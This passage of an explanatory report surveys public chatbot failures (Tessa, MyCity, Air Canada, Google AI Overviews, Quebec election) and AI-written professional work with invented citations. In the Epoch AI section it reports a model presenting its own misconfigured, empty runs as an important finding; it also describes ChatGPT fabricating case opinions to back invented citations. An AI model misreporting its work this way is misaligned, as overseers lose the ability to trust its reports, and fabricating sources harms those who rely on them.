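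| Change something irrelevant | Give the customer a different destination or a ruder tone | The answer stays the same |
| Change something relevant | Move the claim from before the trip to after it | The answer becomes no |
| Check an answer | Show the model the "90 days" advice beside the policy | It notices the contradiction |
| Try an unusual case | The customer has flown out but not yet back | It applies the policy correctly or refers the customer to staff |

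Someone who cares only about reliability can run these tests as readily as someone who wants to know what the model understands, but is less likely to think of them. If a model already scores 95% on ordinary questions, only a person who suspects a shortcut has much reason to swap the actors' names.

A deployer therefore doesn't have to take a side on whether machines have minds, but should not accept a chatbot's good explanation of a policy as evidence that it will apply the policy. None of these accounts makes the model answerable for its mistakes, either. Lin notes that the tribunal in Moffatt's case rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the airline.

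It is still unclear how far good results on one set of questions carry over to another. Queloz and Beckmann hope that developers will eventually use evidence from inside a model to certify which tasks it handles with sound circuitry. For now, a deployer has to judge how much a customer's question can differ from the test questions before the test results stop applying.

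## What has gone wrong when organisations put chatbots in front of the public?

Test results also stop applying when somebody changes the chatbot. Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, did well in a clinical trial. The program later changed, and in 2023 it gave dieting tips to a woman recovering from anorexia.

### Tessa, a tested program that changed

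The charity NEDA wanted the chatbot Tessa to help people at risk of an eating disorder. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team at Washington University in St. Louis worked on it for four years with NEDA's funding, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*.

The researchers deliberately limited Tessa to a decision tree of answers they had written to questions people might ask about body image, weight and food. They tested this version in a clinical trial and considered it effective when they checked in with users six months later, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In February 2022 NEDA began offering Tessa on its website to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those it thought already had one.

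Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added generative AI to all its products, Futurism reported. Tessa could now produce answers that no researcher had written or read. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had made the change without the charity's knowledge or approval, according to Michigan Public (2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, defended his company's decisions but told the Wall Street Journal that it had introduced an AI component in 2022, The Daily Beast reported. Both sides therefore agree that the program changed, but they disagree about whether NEDA approved it.

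Sharon Maxwell, who was recovering from anorexia and campaigned on eating disorders, tried the chatbot in May 2023. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* gives her questions. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it replied that its role was to support and guide "individuals who are struggling with eating disorders", a role NEDA had not given it. She then asked for healthy eating tips and whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her disorder.

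Tessa recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* adds that the chatbot told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and to measure their fat with calipers. Much of this resembles ordinary dieting advice, so a general check for false statements might not have caught it, but it was dangerous for people with eating disorders.

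NEDA publicly dismissed Maxwell's complaint and later deleted that statement. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots, the charity took Tessa down. Cass had made the change in 2022, so the altered program had been available for at least five months.

NEDA needed a new test after any change to the program, and an agreement that Cass would not change it without telling NEDA. NEDA says it did not know about the change, so it could not have ordered a test. The trial was still good evidence about the scripted Tessa, but NEDA's visitors were no longer using that program.

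### MyCity and the warning that replaced a fix

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. It used generative AI and ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. Officials knew what could go wrong. The Markup (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot in a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that the city must not lose people's trust even once.

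The chatbot gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law. It said they could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, which a 2020 city law requires them to accept. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY found these errors by testing the chatbot, and published them in March 2024. The city kept it online, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, but the first visible change was to the warning on the chatbot's page. The page had previously said that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to THE CITY (2024), the new version called it "a beta product", asked users to always double-check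 its information, and told them not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, even though the chatbot was meant to help business owners find out what the law required.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would take. This made its answers inconsistent, as the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) documents. When auditors asked whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It had nothing useful on summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered well when the auditors changed this to "5 year old kid". The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as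 a second language.

The city told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that about 2.25% of its responses had received negative feedback. The auditors disputed both numbers. When they divided by the number of questions people had asked, they got an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. Dividing 50 by the total number of questions gives roughly the city's 2.25%, but that treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' own figure of 71% dissatisfied counts only the ratings, and it may be too high because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave one.

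The chatbot gets about 35 questions a day, few enough for one well-informed employee to read every answer. The city reviewed weekly reports, but the August report recorded no inconsistent answers, even though the auditors had found inconsistency just by asking a question twice.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that the "beta test has ended". Officials had told the auditors that they never planned to move the chatbot out of beta, so the label reflected how the city wanted people to treat it rather than its stage of development.

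MyCity lacked a thorough test by people who knew city law and a decision to keep the chatbot offline until it passed. The city said it had done such testing, but when the auditors asked for evidence, they received a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary did not have enough detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

### Who answers for Air Canada's chatbot?

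Air Canada had a chatbot, of unknown type, on its website to help customers. It gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares. The error came to light because he kept a screenshot and sent it to the airline in February 2023, eleven weeks after first applying for a refund. Three days later, a representative admitted the error and said Air Canada had noted it so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to give him the refund. It offered him a $200 coupon, which he says he did not accept.

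The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a careless false statement had cost someone money. Moffatt had to show five things, and the tribunal found for him on each:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care, because he was its customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading, since it contradicted the airline's policy page.
3. Air Canada had been negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
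4. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. He had no way of knowing that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. He lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted that he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known that he would have to pay full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In the tribunal's view, this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

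The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada, though people often cite it as if it had settled the law. It came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It said its contract terms protected it but did not supply them, and it offered no evidence of what the correct fare would have been. The tribunal did not have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care, or whether a prominent warning would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. A company with good records and a clear warning could still argue both points.

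Even so, three lawyers in South Africa, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), start from the reasoning in Moffatt's case in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* to ask whether a company there would be responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. By July 2026, PYMNTS was reporting that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

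The outcome can be very different when the chatbot belongs to someone else. An Australian company, Inland Fireworks, wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of imported fireworks and asked ChatGPT how to file its application with the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* reports that the company sent the application to a non-existent address the day before the deadline, and the commissioner refused to accept it or allow more time. The company now has to pay an estimated $100,000 or more to have the fireworks destroyed. The commissioner ruled only on the deadline, not on OpenAI's liability, but the company would have had a much better argument if the wrong address had come from a chatbot on the commission's own website.

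For Air Canada, the missing safeguard was cheap. Somebody needed to compare the chatbot's answer on bereavement fares with the page it linked to.

### Google's AI Overviews and the Munich ruling

Google's AI Overviews summarise several pages so that people don't have to read them, and link to the sources. Most overviews are correct, but a wrong one can hurt somebody who never used the search engine.

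In January 2026, a search for the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the shop was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be "extremely careful". The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overview. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" when people typed the shop's name, so even customers who had no suspicions could find the overview.

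The model had apparently mixed up the publisher behind the shop with other companies. Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies. One source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

After the publisher discovered the overviews, its lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Other versions of the overview eventually warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text.

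On 28 May the court granted a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating eight of the ten statements the publishing house had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The legal question was whose statements they were. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious legal violation, because it cannot check every page it lists and nobody could use the internet without search engines. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews.

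The Munich court disagreed, for several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and it contained claims found in none of the sources. Google could check such a text against the linked pages without contacting their owners. People could search the internet perfectly well without overviews. If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the claims.

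Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not generally excuse whoever made it. It compared people who read an overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German law already protects in this way. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check all the links. Air Canada had unsuccessfully made much the same argument about its policy page.

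Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and finds the court's theory of liability more unusual. That theory may not last. Google said it would appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). A Berlin court ruled on AI search results days after the Munich decision, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the two rulings as part of an emerging debate. Google's position was also unusually weak because the worst claims had no source at all. A false claim copied accurately from a website would be a harder case.

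Two safeguards were missing. An automatic check of the overview against its links might have caught the unsupported claims, and someone with the power to act on a complaint could have corrected them in February.

### ChatGPT and the Quebec election

The Quebec election of 5 October 2026 shows that a current chatbot can give bad information without inventing it. An estimated 40% of voters asked a chatbot about the election. McGill University researchers who tracked the chatbots' answers described their findings to Canadian MPs three days after the vote, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026).

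ChatGPT can search the web, but almost all newsrooms in Quebec had blocked AI chatbots from collecting their articles, in a dispute over permission and payment, so the chatbots used other sources. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a single hobby website, which was full of errors and which its owner had built with AI. ChatGPT also recommended a political party on some days and not on others.

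Taylor Owen, one of the researchers, told the MPs that there was "nothing nefarious" in what the website's owner had done, and he did not accuse the publishers or the chatbots' designers of bad intentions either. The newsrooms were protecting their work, the hobbyist was sharing information, and ChatGPT used the sources it could access. In June the federal government had made it illegal to knowingly spread false election information to disrupt a vote, but that law does not cover an accident like this one.

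Owen concluded that a large number of people had "likely" received false information, but the testimony leaves the size of the harm uncertain. It does not show that 39% of the advice was false, because a site with many errors also contains correct information. The two percentages should not be multiplied, because the 40% of voters used various chatbots, not only ChatGPT.

The report includes no response from OpenAI. In a separate case, a Liberal MP said that a chatbot had sent people who wanted to volunteer for his campaign to a Conservative office, and that the company behind it was "very helpful" once it knew. A wrong address is easy to report because the person who turns up there notices, but a voter who reads a wrong account of a party's policy probably won't notice the error.

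Checking that each answer matches its source might have caught Google's mistake, but it would not have helped in Quebec, because an answer can accurately repeat a bad source. ChatGPT needed some check on the quality of the source, especially once it was relying on one obscure website for so many answers.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who found the error | First response to the complaint or report | Missing safeguard |
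|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | A campaigner in recovery | NEDA dismissed it, then took the chatbot down | A new test after the program changed |
| MyCity | Journalists | The city strengthened the warning and promised fixes | A thorough test against city law, with the chatbot offline until it passed |
| Air Canada | A customer | The airline admitted the error but refused the refund | A comparison with the linked policy page |
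| AI Overviews | The company it described | Google sent the lawyers to an online form | A comparison with the sources, and someone to act on complaints |
| ChatGPT in Quebec | University researchers | None reported | A check on the quality of the source |

In both the Tessa and Quebec cases, something changed that the people relying on the chatbot could not see. Cass altered Tessa's program. In Quebec, newsrooms cut off the supply of good articles, which shows that a chatbot's answers can get worse even if nobody updates it. Deployers can also change a chatbot on purpose within hours. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking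 Trump* (2026). A test on its first day would not have accurately shown how it behaved two days later.

New York, Air Canada and Google all expected users to do some of the checking. A link or a warning is easy to add and can help a careful reader, but each organisation already had the correct information or could get it much more easily than its users could. An organisation that knows a particular answer is wrong, but warns only that answers may be wrong, is keeping the most useful information from its users.

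Official branding probably made matters worse. People had good reason to expect that an eating disorder charity would not suggest a crash diet, and that a city would know its own laws. None of these cases measures how much the branding added to people's trust. It did matter legally for Moffatt, because his claim depended on the chatbot being part of Air Canada's website.

People could report errors to these organisations, but their complaints did not reliably lead to a correction. MyCity had a feedback form and rating buttons, Google had an online form, and Moffatt reached an employee who agreed with him. NEDA had the least formal process but acted fastest once it had the screenshots.

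### How far can cases like these be trusted?

In all five cases, someone other than the deployer discovered the error. This is partly a result of how cases become public. When a deployer catches a mistake before launch, usually nobody is harmed and the mistake goes unreported. Alaska's court system caught its chatbot inventing a law school, and outsiders know about it only because the people involved were willing to talk.

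News reports cover chatbot failures, not the many customers who get the right baggage allowance. These five cases can therefore show how harm happens but not how often, and they aren't evidence that most public chatbots fail.

Published cases make failure look more typical of chatbots than it is, but they also leave out most individual errors. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a refund of about $880 for more than a year, and Maxwell knew enough about eating disorders to recognise bad advice. Someone who follows a wrong answer and never finds out will not appear in any database. Opposing lawyers can catch invented citations in court filings, but nobody is paid to look for mistakes in a customer's chat about refunds.

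The cases that become known are also unusual, in that they tend to involve a well-known organisation and advice that sounds absurd or shocking when quoted. A chatbot that tells landlords they may discriminate is more newsworthy than one that gives a slightly outdated fee, though the outdated fee may cost more people money.

To learn how often a chatbot fails, an expert has to mark the answers in a random sample of its conversations. User ratings can't replace this, as the gap between 2.25% and 71% at MyCity shows. To judge a chatbot fairly, we would also need to know what help people would have got without it. The New Yorkers who asked about trash collection might have waited on the telephone, found the right page themselves, or given up.

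### The version of Tessa that worked

The scripted version of Tessa has better evidence behind it than any other public chatbot discussed here. Researchers decided what it was for, wrote its answers, tested it on users and checked the results six months later, all before NEDA offered it to the public. Its success now appears mostly as background in accounts of Tessa's failure.

The trial took place before the public launch, so it shows that the program could help people in a study but doesn't show how well it worked for everyone who found it on NEDA's website. The program also had a narrow task. A program with a fixed set of answers can do little for someone who asks an unexpected question, which is a large part of why companies like Cass add generative AI.

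In exchange, an expert could read everything the scripted Tessa was able to say before any visitor saw it. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team chose this design because they did not want to leave any wording to chance with people at risk of harming themselves. But a script can still contain errors. Air Canada's chatbot may well have been scripted too, and if it was, any employee who knew the refund policy could have found the wrong rule by reading the script.

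## What happens when unchecked machine text is handed in as professional work?

Unlike a customer using a chatbot, the reader of a lawyer's brief or a consultant's report assumes that a qualified person wrote and checked it. A judge relies on the lawyer's signature, and a government department relies on the name of the firm it paid for expertise.

Readers used to have a fairly good reason to trust such documents on sight. A well-organised brief with thirty citations took days to write, and someone who had spent those days had probably read the cases. A language model can produce the structure, the citations and the measured tone in a minute, whether or not anyone has opened a source. Most readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text, so they still treat these features as signs of care.

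Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a case that no citation check would catch. Every reference in a historical report is real and supports its sentence, but the report's main causal claim repeats another historian's, and nobody has checked the documents that count against it. Jing makes a conceptual argument and doesn't show how often this happens. The case is still a useful warning about the evidence from courts and journals, because invented citations are the easiest kind of unchecked work to prove.

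### The six cases that did not exist

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers, from the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT to research their opposition to a motion to dismiss. They later explained that their subscription to a legal database gave them little access to federal cases. According to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations.

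When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers who had cited them stood by them. They submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based largely on what they did after the challenge. Their original mistake looks like many others made in good faith. They asked a question, got a competent-looking answer and passed it on. If they had looked up the cases when the other side first objected, they could have withdrawn them and apologized. Asking ChatGPT for copies did not verify the cases, because the program that had invented them could just as easily invent their text.

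Charlotin also lists a case from before *Mata*, in which Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a submission he had written partly with ChatGPT. But courts and professional guidance usually cite *Mata*, so lawyers have had a prominent warning since June 2023.

### More than two thousand court decisions

The problem continued after the warning. By 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. Earlier counts come from the database itself and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The daily averages in the table are calculated from the totals.

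| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew faster and faster in 2025, but for most of 2026 it grew by a steady five cases a day. That rate is still high, but it no longer supports the headline that growth in cases is speeding up.

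With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Most entries concern fake citations, while others concern false quotations or real cases that a filing misdescribed. Some entries, including several of the earliest, involve people who represented themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' errors.

The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in cases, because better searching should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but a judge who had never heard of hallucinated citations would not have written a decision about them, so a later search would find nothing. The database also cannot show what share of filings contain invented material, because nobody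 has counted the filings that were checked and found sound.

Specialist tools reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Those products have probably changed since, but a lawyer who pays for a legal tool has more reason than a ChatGPT user to think that someone else has checked its answers.

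### What the sanctions cost, and who pays

Judges have lost patience with lawyers who say they didn't know about the risks of AI. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," one wrote in a ruling reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

The larger sums that lawyers are ordered to pay over false citations usually compensate other people for their work. In June 2026, a Canadian lawyer who had used fabricated citations had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who said this was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New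 York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Generating a false citation takes almost no effort, but the other side has to search for the case, fail to find it, and then convince a judge that it doesn't exist.

Clients can suffer too. The New York judge's sanction ended the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The plaintiffs presumably had to find another lawyer.

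A lawyer who cites invented cases may still reach the right conclusion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. The judge who ordered one lawyer to take the three-hour course still granted part of that lawyer's motion.

New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony is harder to find than a citation to a nonexistent case. Looking up the citations would not have exposed it, and someone had to compare the testimony with the trial record.

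In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a filing that attributed fake quotations to real cases. When told about this, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases had decided. He evidently thought the complaint was only about the quotation marks, when the problem was that nobody had checked his argument against the decisions. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. The court did not penalise the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself.

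Courts rely on each side to check the other, which works less well if both leave their research to a machine. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Few consultancy reports are checked by an opponent who is paid to find mistakes. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. The review cost about A$440,000.

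Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had not written. He found other references to work that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

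The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but Rudge told the Guardian in October 2025 that the new version sometimes cited several real sources where the first had cited one invented source. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence.

His inference is plausible but not conclusive, since a consultant may know from experience that something is true and look for a reference afterwards. But the department had paid for an independent assessment with its reasons set out, and if a conclusion stays the same whatever the footnotes contain, they don't give the reader a reason to believe it. Rudge caught the invented book because he happened to know the supposed author's work, but an official without that knowledge would have seen an ordinary reference in a long list.

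### Invented references in research papers

Researchers rely on references in much the same way, and invented ones have got past expert reviewers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found at least 100 invented references across more than 50 papers.

About 1% of the papers were therefore affected. If a typical paper has 40 references, roughly one reference in 2,000 was invented. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but readers can check its examples by searching for the titles. The conference organisers correctly responded that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The experiments may be sound even if a co-author used a chatbot to fill in the bibliography.

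Another study from January 2026, by Yusuke Sakai, Hidetaka Kamigaito and Taro Watanabe, looked at papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Almost 300 papers cited at least one work that didn't exist, and most of these papers were from 2025. People who write and review papers in this field know better than almost anyone that language models make up references. That knowledge didn't help when nobody checked the references, and reviewers with several papers to judge sensibly spend their time on the methods.

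These studies measure a real but narrow problem. They can't detect misuse of real sources, which was the more common error in Fan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 with web search.

### Would current models' work pass inside an organisation?

The court cases and papers show what people failed to check, often in the output of models that are now old. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six newer models tasks from its own work to test whether a careful employer would accept the results without repairs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

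The October round tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

Epoch judged the results against requirements it would also apply to a person's work, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it.

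Some of the defects were easy to see, such as a chart by Fable 5.1 that was so crowded it communicated little, even though the model had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Other defects were noticeable only to a reader who understood the work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

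A manager who saw only the finished report would have read about an interesting weakness in the models. The numbers were accurate but the report misinterpreted them, so checking them against the data would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, someone had to ask why so many runs had returned nothing.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed broader judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

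The test is small, and Epoch both chose the tasks and judged the results. It also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task is reasonable if the aim is to find out what remains to be automated, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do. As Hong and colleagues point out, a score of 65% also doesn't mean that the work is 65% done, since the missing parts may be the hardest.

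In a larger test of paid freelance work, AI systems have improved rapidly from a low base. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began. Better supporting software accounts for part of the gain. The system used Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since overtaken.

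### The cost to the colleague who has to repair it

A report that meets two thirds of the requirements can save time if its author repairs the rest. If the author passes it on unread, a colleague has to repair it, usually knowing less about what the document was for. Such work is popularly called "workslop". In Harvard Business Review in September 2025, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University described it as AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

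In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month and estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

The $9 million figure is much less reliable than it looks. It multiplies one set of estimates from memory by another. Respondents also judged for themselves whether a document came from AI and whether it was worthless, and annoyed readers may be too quick to conclude both. The survey did not compare this lost time with the time people lose to bad reports that colleagues write themselves, a common complaint long before ChatGPT. The calculation also did not subtract the time senders saved, or the value of AI-assisted documents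 that were good enough to draw no complaints. BetterUp sells training to employers, so it benefits if they worry about the problem.

The survey does support the more modest conclusion that many employees believe they are fixing problems the sender should have fixed. Around half of the respondents also saw the colleague who had sent the work as less creative, capable and reliable. The legal cases provide firmer evidence of the time lost, since lawyers record their hours, but we can learn little from them about an ordinary office.

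### When AI drafts improve professional work

Professionals also made mistakes before they had language models. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of citations misrepresented their source in some way. An organisation that bans AI drafts may wait longer for its documents, and some will still contain errors.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 controlled experiment, found both large benefits and a serious risk in using GPT-4. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without the model. On 18 realistic tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and planning its launch, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of them and worked 25% faster. Graders rated their work about 40% higher in quality.

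The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with details from interviews to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. Without AI, about 84% reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4. Graders still gave the AI users' written recommendations higher marks for quality.

The same tool improved the work on one set of tasks and made it more persuasive but less accurate on another. The consultants had no reliable way to know beforehand which kind of task they had. GPT-4 is old, and a current model might solve the investment problem easily, but the same difficulty would probably arise with some harder task. The experiment measured the effect of having AI, not of checking its drafts, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain if the consultants had checked everything.

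### Disclose the tool, or answer for the content?

The two main ways professions can respond are to require people to disclose AI use and to hold them responsible for whatever they submit, however they wrote it. Many do both. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks authors to disclose AI assistance and holds them responsible for the text's accuracy.

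Disclosure gives readers information they can't get from the document itself. If Deloitte's first version had mentioned GPT-4o, officials might have looked more closely at the references. But the label "used AI" covers both an author who had AI correct the grammar and one who had it write the whole report. As AI use becomes normal, most documents will carry the label, and readers will learn little from it.

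Disclosure can also penalise honest people. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Someone who discloses using AI and checks the draft thoroughly may therefore look worse than a colleague who uses it without checking or disclosing. Enforcing a disclosure rule would also require a reliable way to detect AI text, and as Brinsa notes, a detector can give reason to doubt who wrote a brief but can't establish what the law says.

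Responsibility for content avoids these problems because it applies to any false statement, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Some courts have made the duty more specific. UNC Law Library mentions a rule change that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can't honestly sign that without opening the cases, and the accuracy requirement also covers real cases that a brief misdescribes.

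The objection to relying on responsibility is that American lawyers were already answerable for their filings when *Mata* was decided, and there have been more than a thousand similar American cases since. A penalty deters people only if they expect someone to find the error, and outside the courts that expectation is often weak.

Personal responsibility is still the better basic rule, because the author can check a document with less effort than its readers. It works best when the author also leaves a record that others can inspect. Jing proposes that readers should be able to return to the source material, separate facts from inferences, and find someone who will answer objections and withdraw a conclusion if necessary. A short note on what the author verified would therefore be more useful than a general statement that AI was involved. For example, a judge learns what she needs to know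 from "I have read every case cited here," and the author faces a clear penalty if the statement is false.

The person who signs a document also needs enough time to check it. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge may have been right to spare him, but a last-minute signature gives the reader no reason to think anyone has checked the brief.

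## Do people catch the errors, and do warnings or human review help?

Even with time to check, people can miss an AI's mistakes or fail to get a good answer from a model capable of giving one. Researchers have studied both problems by giving people AI answers and comparing how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together perform.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

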